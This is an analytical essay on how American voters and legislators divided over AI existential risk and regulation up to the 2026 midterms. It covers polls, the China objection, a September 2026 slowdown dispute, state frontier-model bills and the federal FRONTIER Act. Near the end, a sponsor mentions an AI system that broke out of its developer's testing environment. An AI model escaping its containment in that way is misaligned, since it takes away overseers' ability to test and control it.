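The polls' questions differ, and YouGov's from early 2026 covers every technology, including nuclear weapons. But the right was ahead in all the polls from 2023, and the left was ahead in all those from 2026.

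When YouGov repeated its question, concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by 1 point among conservatives, so almost all of the new gap came from the left. On climate change, by contrast, Republican belief in its effects fell while Democratic belief rose. Conservatives have not decided that AI is safe, but the share who fear extinction did not grow over three years in which models became much more capable and warnings became louder.

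The change of president is one possible reason. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. Although Republicans had become more confident in AI, 57 percent of them still wanted strict regulation, as did 62 percent of Democrats.

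### How seriously do people mean it?

Polls give very different impressions of how many people expect a catastrophe. In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, with no difference between Harris and Trump voters (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Another 20 percent called the risk significant, and 26 percent moderate. The 63 percent figure includes all three groups, and someone who picks "moderate" may not expect it to happen.

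Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat AI as a political priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June 2026, 27 percent thought extinction was likely, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculates that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely without ranking AI highly. They make up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

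They may have hardly thought about the question, or they may think voting will not help. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job, also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told Ortutay and Sanders.

AI became a more important issue to voters before the midterms, though not every poll showed this. In September, Alex Bores, the New York Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped to defeat, founded an organisation on AI safety. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last among 13 issues in a survey of 1,502 registered voters that the organisation commissioned. Voters of both parties agreed that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. That agreement may partly reflect the question's wording, since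 few people would tell a pollster that billionaires should decide.

A Quinnipiac University poll also found that 52 percent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The difference affects policy because rules against misuse can rely on police and export controls, which conservatives usually accept. Controlling an AI that acts on its own would probably require the government to inspect how companies train their models.

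### The China objection

The most common reason for refusing to slow down is that China might not slow down. On this view, dangerous AI would still be built if the United States held back, but the Chinese government would have it first and could use it to dominate other countries.

The objection that slowing AI development could mean falling behind China divides voters more than the danger of extinction does. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's conclusion that people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. On a separate question about the benefits of AI, 40 percent of Trump voters and 28 percent of Harris voters wanted companies to keep building more powerful systems.

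Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development, to manage the risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities of every group (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Fox did not mention that careful development might mean the United States loses its lead. The consensus disappeared when Politico included that possibility in its question.

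The two sides often disagree about what winning would mean. Trump argues that whoever wins in AI wins overall, which assumes that the winner can control what it builds. People who fear extinction doubt that assumption. They think Americans would be no better off if an American laboratory lost control of its AI than if a Chinese one did.

People could agree on the odds and still disagree about a slowdown. Suppose, using invented numbers, a slowdown cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 10 percent to 5 percent but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 percent to 50 percent. The increase is six times as large as the reduction, so the slowdown makes sense only to someone who thinks losing control is more than six times as bad as a Chinese lead. Anyone who takes extinction literally will think so. But someone who expects China to build the same AI just as carelessly may think the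 slowdown would not reduce the chance of losing control at all.

For this reason, many advocates want China to slow down too, with inspections to check that it does. That would answer the objection in principle, but it would require a treaty, and Republican voters prefer that the United States act alone.

Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher who was frustrated with Trump, rejected the objection on moral grounds. She told Ortutay and Sanders that she did not understand why China's progress should stop Americans from being "more humane about it". In that AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a highly important goal for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

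### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, national leaders took clear and opposite positions on existential risk for the first time. On September 12, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that people could lose control of AI and calling for slower development. He proposed independent oversight of how companies develop models, regulation of the whole industry and a global agreement, according to the Chinese news report *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Google's leaders among the supporters.

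Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also blamed "negative forces" for stirring up fears of things that would never happen, 凤凰网 reported. Democrats began using his answer against Republicans in the midterm campaign.

Vance gave a different reason on September 14. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", according to a transcript posted by Rupar (2026), and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. Even if he is right to suspect the companies' motives, the danger could be real, and a rule that helps Anthropic could still prevent a disaster.

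Vance wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks of AI and keep the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) reported that he also said Americans "should not be scared". A Republican voter could have concluded from this that AI was safe, that it was risky but manageable, or that the companies had hidden motives.

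If voters follow elite cues, Republicans should have become less worried after these statements and Democrats more worried. The closest comparison is between two polls about the speed of AI development.

| Share who think AI is moving too fast | YouGov, July 25–27 | AP-NORC, September 24–28 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 63% | 64% |
| Democrats | 68% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 54% |
| Partisan gap (points) | +12 | +22 |

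The gap grew by 10 points, mostly because more Democrats were worried. But the pollsters worded the question differently, and about one in ten people gave YouGov no opinion, while almost everyone answered AP-NORC. If the July gap had about the same margin of error as AP-NORC's, 6.5 points, sampling error could also put the 10-point change off by about 9 points. The polls suggest that the parties moved apart but don't prove it.

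In a poll on September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump's statements could explain the gap if they reassured his own voters, but Republicans may have been less worried before he spoke.

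Trump's statements also coincided with other events that could have changed opinions. Coxon's resignation and the executives' warnings gave voters of both parties new reasons to worry, and campaign advertising was increasing. Democrats may have been responding to the warnings, to Trump's dismissal of them or to their own candidates. As Merkley and Stecula argued about Republicans and climate change, people sometimes react more to the other party's leaders than to their own.

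Trump's cue clearly had a limited effect on his voters. In the Politico poll, which overlapped with his first statements, more of them wanted to pause development than to continue it. About half of all respondents thought the executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, The Express Tribune reported.

Trump's own message also became less clear. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that he held a summit at the end of September with AI leaders, including representatives of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force", a name that implies AI might become far more capable than people, which is a premise of the warnings he had dismissed.

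### Which messages work?

More Americans support slowing AI development than stopping it. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options, and 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference. Most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm humans, but they were optimistic about what it could do for science.

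Small changes in wording seem to matter less when a question doesn't mention a cost. In April 2023 YouGov asked in three ways whether people supported a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58 percent with no explanation, 61 percent with an argument for the pause and 60 percent with arguments on both sides. But each argument was only one sentence, much less than people would hear in a campaign, and neither came from a party leader.

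Messages that appeal to conservative values may persuade conservatives better than general warnings. In experiments published in 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection after reading about pollution as contamination of something pure. A message about harm to nature worked less well. Advocates of AI regulation might similarly argue that AI's builders want to replace God's creation, as religious conservatives already do. But this argument could put off secular liberals, so advocates would need different messages for different audiences.

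Toscano and Stone asked voters whether they agreed with various statements about AI. One of the two most popular was the populist claim that AI worked "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helped to install a rich elite. Voters split 32 percent to 31 on the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI was possibly the best thing civilisation had created. Agreement with a pollster's statement is weak evidence, and the popular one concerned power and work, not extinction. Still, the result suggests that distrust of the people building AI could unite more voters than a prediction about the end of humanity.

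Warnings of extinction do not seem to make people care less about present harms, an effect some critics on the left have feared. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, while others read about immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

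The result weakens the critics' claim about public opinion, but not their concern about money and legislators' time, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known attempt to unite the left and right over existential risk is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

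Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and an adviser to the Vatican on AI also signed. The best-known politicians and officials among them had already left office, so they did not have to run for re-election.

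Mousicos reported that in a survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, 58 percent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything, and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it.

The statement was easy to agree on partly because it left open who would enforce the prohibition, how inspectors would recognise superintelligence in development and what would happen if China refused. Bannon and Rice would probably answer these questions differently. When legislators proposed a ban in Congress in 2026, its leading sponsors, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, were both from the left.

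### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further than the statement by proposing a specific remedy. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to give the department information about their models and could not release them without taking part in the testing. A company that broke the rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

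The department would look for signs that a model could escape human control or help an enemy build weapons. It would also give Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill avoids some old disputes. Congress would not need to create a new agency, because the Department of Energy already runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Conservatives also tend to trust the government more on national security than on business regulation. In 2023 the same two senators proposed having an independent oversight body issue licences, which would have raised the argument about the size of government more directly.

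But a company that must take part in a government programme before it can release a product still needs something close to a licence. Trump's September promise not to hinder the industry, and his administration's opposition to a much milder safety bill in Utah, suggest that the White House would oppose such a requirement. Hawley is also unusual among Republicans, so his support for mandatory testing doesn't show that many others in the party would back it.

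### Advice on avoiding a party label

Safety advocates have long worried that their cause would become partisan. Much of their advice to each other on preventing this is about what to say and who should say it. They recommend appealing to shared values, such as the safety of future generations, and describing AI risk as a technical problem like aircraft safety. They also recommend briefing politicians and journalists from both sides at the same time, so that neither side's leaders become the public face of the issue.

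Some advise advocates to keep a friendly distance from AI ethics groups, because conservatives associate those groups' work on discrimination with the left. That might reassure Republicans, but advocates could also lose allies who know how to pass laws. Unions and civil rights groups helped defend state AI laws, and they have less reason to help people who avoid being seen with them.

Other proposals would have experts settle as much as possible before politicians take sides. Companies could report accidents confidentially to a shared database, as pilots do, and independent laboratories could publish standard tests of dangerous abilities. Clear evidence of a problem helped keep the ozone layer from becoming a party issue. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a standards body, according to a headline in The Express Tribune.

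Experts working quietly with the industry could look like the arrangement Vance warned about. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so voters might reject a standard because those leaders helped write it. Working quietly also gives up the public pressure that legislators need to resist well-funded opponents.

Humans First soon gave up on being nonpartisan, so separate conservative and progressive groups may be more practical than a neutral one. But these groups can come to demand different things. Conservative groups may settle for protecting children, while progressive ones ask for public ownership.

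A more basic objection is that advocates cannot control whether the issue becomes partisan. David Karol argued that interest groups drive this process on other issues. If the same is true of AI, companies that would lose money from a slowdown will look for a party to defend them, however carefully advocates choose their words. Advocates might then do better to work with whichever party is willing to act. Democrats have produced most of the proposals, but even with control of Congress they cannot enact them without Republican help.

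If AI regulation became identified with one party, the harm would depend on how much regulation is necessary. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans support keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders, even though gun policy divides the parties bitterly. Narrow AI rules, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents, could probably survive a similar conflict. A long pause or a treaty with China would be much more vulnerable, because one party could end it after winning an election.

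## How Congress and the states have voted

In late 2024, neither party had "become synonymous with either regulating or supporting the technology", according to the Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration*. The House had a task force on AI with 12 members from each party. In May 2025, nearly every House Republican voted for a bill that would have banned state AI laws for ten years. Less than six weeks later, nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the ban.

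### The ten-year ban

The ban was a small part of Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, which passed the House by 215 to 214. All the Democrats who voted opposed the bill, as did two Republicans.

Senate Republicans wanted to pass the bill under budget rules that require only a simple majority, but those rules exclude provisions with little effect on spending or revenue. They therefore tied the ban to federal funding, which states would receive in exchange for a "pause" in AI regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed with Ted Cruz on a shorter ban with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children. She abandoned the deal within a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

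| Vote in 2025 | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, to pass the bill with the ban in it | 0% | 99% | −99 |
| Senate, to remove the ban | 100% | 98% | +2 |

Neither vote measures what Republicans thought of state AI laws. House members were voting on a bill about taxes and health care, and at least one, Marjorie Taylor Greene, did not know it included a ban on such laws.

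The Senate vote was about the ban alone, but more Republicans voted to remove the ban than opposed the idea. The 47 members of the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans to remove it. Once the deal had collapsed and those four votes were certain, the other 48 Republicans who voted for removal could not have saved the ban, and voting to keep it would have annoyed their governors. Even Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it. The investment firm Lux Capital noted that the one senator who did not, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, had just announced that he would not run again.

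Senators could also reject this ban and still favour preemption, because the ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a national one. The vote shows that few senators would publicly defend having no rules at all, but the 99 who rejected the ban did not necessarily want states to regulate frontier models.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes their failure to the same coalition as before, which ran from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders and included child-safety groups. It argues that Scalise and Cruz might have been willing to negotiate but united their opponents by starting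 with preemption and no serious federal standard. The two gave up before a vote, so legislators never had to take a recorded position.

Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws in the second week of December. That same week Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, weakened the state's bill on frontier models, Transformer reported. Trump and Hochul were both moving toward weaker state regulation, though Sanders and Schneier thought Trump's order had "clarified the ideological alignments" on AI before the midterms.

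In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected deadlock and lawsuits over the order, and little other policy activity before the midterms. That was roughly right about Congress. In the states, the order's clearest success was in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the discrimination law and legislators replaced it. But the order may have contributed little to that change, since Colorado's leaders were already considering revisions in September 2025, according to a second study from the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

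The executive order did not stop states from regulating frontier models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois went further that spring. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to rely on lawsuits and on withholding federal money.

The White House also began offering a voluntary alternative to state rules. In June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call (2026). In September AI companies signed a White House accord that relied on their own safeguards, outside audits and oversight by their boards. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had started the discussions and circulated language for the accord. The accord left room for later legislation but created no regulator.

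### Votes in the states

State legislators have voted on AI far more often than Congress has. The table covers state senates, including those of two Republican states, Texas and Tennessee. It uses the vote totals to calculate the smallest share of each party's senators who could have voted yes. In New York, for example, 58 senators voted for the RAISE Act but Democrats held 41 seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans must have supported it.

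| Bill | Subject | Seats (D–R) | Senate vote | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Frontier models | 31–9 | 30–9 | At least 68% | At least 0% |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Frontier models | 30–10 | 29–8 | At least 63% | At least 0% |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Frontier models | 41–22 | 58–1 | At least 88% | At least 77% |
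| California SB 243, 2025 | Chatbots and child safety | 30–10 | 33–3 | At least 77% | At least 30% |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act, 2024 | Deepfakes of voices and likenesses | 6–27 | 30–0 | All who voted | All who voted |
| Texas HB 149, 2025 | Harmful uses of AI | 11–20 | 31–0 | All | All |
| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 | Discrimination | 23–12 | 28–7 | At least 70% | At least 42% |
| Colorado SB 26-189, 2026 | Notice and appeals, replacing the 2024 law | 23–12 | 34–1 | At least 96% | At least 92% |

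Republican support for California's two frontier AI bills was probably close to zero. The vote totals don't show how Republicans voted, but the number of votes against nearly matches the number of Republicans. When the California Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024, only one senator voted no. By August nine did, even though amendments had weakened the bill.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test whether their most expensive models could cause a catastrophe, and to be able to shut those models down. It also divided Democrats, and at least a dozen of the 62 Democrats in the state Assembly did not vote for it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not companies used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which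 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Most Republicans still seem to have opposed it.

New York's senators hardly disagreed on the RAISE Act, which covers a similar subject, and the Assembly passed it by 119 to 22. At least 16 Republicans must have voted for it there, since the Assembly had only 103 Democrats. So a bill on frontier models does not have to split the parties, even when Democrats write it. Legislators voted before Hochul weakened the bill, so her changes do not explain the agreement. New York Republicans may have cared less about the bill because fewer of the companies it covered were in their state, or they may have seen no point in opposing a majority that did not need their votes.

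Illinois passed a stricter law, SB 315, shortly before June 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It was the first in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI laboratories. Democrats hold about two-thirds of the seats in both chambers of the Illinois legislature, so its passage alone is weak evidence about Republican support.

### Which subjects divide the parties

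Deepfakes have divided legislators least. Tennessee, Blackburn's state, passed a law protecting people's voices from AI imitation with no votes against it. In April 2025 the US House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them. Both opponents were Republicans. Trump signed the bill the next month. A deepfake has an identifiable victim, and a ban on publishing it barely affects the company that trained the model.

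Child safety draws nearly as much agreement. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. The California Senate passed it in the same month as SB 53. Only three senators voted against SB 243, while eight voted against SB 53. This is the best comparison available because the same people voted on both bills, and both placed duties on AI companies. Agreement on child safety does not guarantee a law, though, as the failure of Ron DeSantis's proposal in Florida showed.

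Discrimination by AI has divided the parties most sharply. In February 2025 the Virginia Senate passed a bill to address it in decisions such as hiring and lending. The vote was 21 to 19, which matched the balance between the parties, and the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed the bill. A similar law in Colorado had won some Republican votes, so a party-line split was not inevitable on this issue either.

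Texas legislators found wording that both parties could accept. The state's law forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. The law also bans AI designed to encourage self-harm. An earlier Texas proposal was much closer to Colorado's law. As in Colorado in 2026, a bill won nearly unanimous support after its sponsor removed the duties that businesses disliked most.

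State votes on frontier models have been mixed, nearly unanimous in New York and close to party-line in California. These few bills all passed at least one chamber, and bills that failed might look more partisan. But the pattern resembles that of state laws from 2019 to 2022, when the parties agreed more easily on narrow duties than on broad duties for private business.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt at a national law on frontier models has come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had helped lead the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first version, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, appeared in June 2026. It covered workers, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

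Industry groups, unions, civil rights groups and the House Democratic commission on AI opposed the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the bill's preemption clause.

Obernolte and Trahan cut the draft down to the part about catastrophic risks and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Its three Republican sponsors were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and its three Democratic sponsors were Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

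The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a violent or financial crime without human oversight, or escaping control. The bill places more duties on larger developers.

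| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for an independent audit every year |
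| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough, with a report at least every six months |

The audit of a large developer only checks whether the company keeps its own promises, so a company that promised to test each model for one day would pass if it did so. The licensed organisation that assesses a very large developer could object that one day was too short. That organisation would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's standard for acceptable safety.

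The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to stop developing or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Companies that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. The bill would make this the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This limit might have complicated the June export controls on Anthropic's models if the administration had justified them as a response to an imminent catastrophe.

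### What states would lose

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to catastrophic risk in the areas of disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, enforce general laws and decide what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal law.

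The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws the clause is aimed at: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause would apply to laws that states passed before Congress acted, and a court might have to settle that.

The clause is narrower than the one in June but, unlike that one, has no end date. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and co-founder of the Public First network, made this point in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He also objected that states would lose their powers immediately while the federal system would take years to build. Even on the bill's own schedule, the Commerce Department would have six months to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after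 the first licence to hire an assessor. Carson also complained that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, and that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Some supporters of safety rules viewed the bill much more favourably. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the June draft "net-negative as written", but called FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, liked the competition the bill would create among private assessors. But a company might prefer a lenient assessor, so the system depends on the government revoking bad assessors' licences.

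King also found loopholes. A start-up that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would not count even as "large," because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. The government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing would not be covered.

Critics on the other side question whether companies should face binding duties at all. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements when the June draft appeared, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Republican sponsors anticipated this objection. Franklin said in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would spare small companies "unnecessary federal red tape", while Subramanyam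 called the danger "a four-alarm fire". Houchin mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. All three could support the same text for different reasons.

The House sent the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by September. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

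Trahan announced a stronger version on December 1 in an essay for Transformer, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories and require developers to report near misses as well as accidents. The government could order specific fixes or pause a model whenever a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately, whereas the July bill allows a pause only when the risk is imminent. She described the original requirements as the best that had seemed possible in a Republican Congress, and as "table stakes" in the next one. It was unclear whether her Republican partners would support the stronger version.

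### What a Democratic Congress can pass

In November, Democrats won seven Senate seats from Republicans, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, raising their total from 47 to at least 54. On November 5, with some votes still to count, they were on track for more than 250 of the 435 House seats, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). Hashim thought Democrats could end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats.

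These majorities would let Democrats decide which bills get a vote, but Democrats couldn't make those bills law on their own. Ending Senate debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so they would need six Republicans if they held 54 seats and four if they held 56. They could change that rule with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if Hashim's highest numbers proved right, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override one.

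The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a law stronger than FRONTIER in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, with narrower preemption. He thought it might even include strict liability for developers or a pause on data centres. He believed the scale of the defeat would embolden Republicans to defy Trump. He also thought that Trump, who hates losing, might blame the advisers who had steered him towards the industry and sign the bill.

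Each step is plausible, but the forecast comes true only if all of them happen. If there is a 70 percent chance that Democrats agree on a bill early in the year, a 60 percent chance that enough Republican senators then join them, and a 50 percent chance that Trump then signs it, the chance of a law is only 21 percent. These numbers are invented, and more optimistic estimates for each step would give a much higher figure, but they show how a law can be much more likely than before and still be unlikely. Transformer's June article *The best AI bill yet may not get far* was also doubtful.

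Other observers were more cautious. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stressed that Trump keeps his veto. Franzen saw no single Democratic mandate on AI, since the party had won with very different candidates and in very different states. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the technology writer Casey Newton pointed out that many politicians demanded rules for social media platforms after 2016, but Congress never passed meaningful ones, and judges and juries did most of the regulating.

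Investigations are more likely than laws, because a committee chair can issue a subpoena without Republican votes or the president's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to check their records and prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. "Lawyer up," said Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House oversight committee. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a tracker of Democrats' plans, quotes Hakeem Jeffries promising an inquiry into Nvidia and "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

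### Likelier but more partisan?

Democratic control probably makes federal rules on AI more likely, and it gives Democrats less reason to write them with Republicans. Trahan needed a Republican partner to have any chance of a vote in 2026, but she will not need one in the House in 2027. Her party's committee chairs can add labour protections or rules against discrimination, which would please allies who disliked FRONTIER but lose Republican votes. The investigations could also reduce Republican support, because an inquiry into Trump's officials connects AI with corruption, and Republicans may feel obliged to defend the president.

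The Senate's 60-vote rule encourages bipartisan votes, but only weakly. In a Senate with 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, a bill could pass with the votes of every Democrat and four Republicans, a partisan gap of 91 points. Among voters, the gap on whether AI needs more regulation was 13 points in October. A law that most Republican voters say they want in principle could therefore pass with support from almost no Republican senators.

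Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, may be the best chance of winning stronger federal rules. The industry needs Democratic votes to get a national standard through the new Congress, and Democrats need someone to persuade the president to accept strong rules. Companies that face an audit law in Illinois, and perhaps soon in other states, have a growing reason to accept federal audits in exchange for a single set of rules. But the unions and civil rights groups that rely on state laws would resist giving them up.

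If Trump signed an AI law, Republican voters would have a reason to accept it, as Republican senators accepted arms control once Reagan had negotiated it. A veto would give those voters a reason to oppose the law, and Republican legislators would have to choose publicly between their president and a position that most of their voters held before he took a side.
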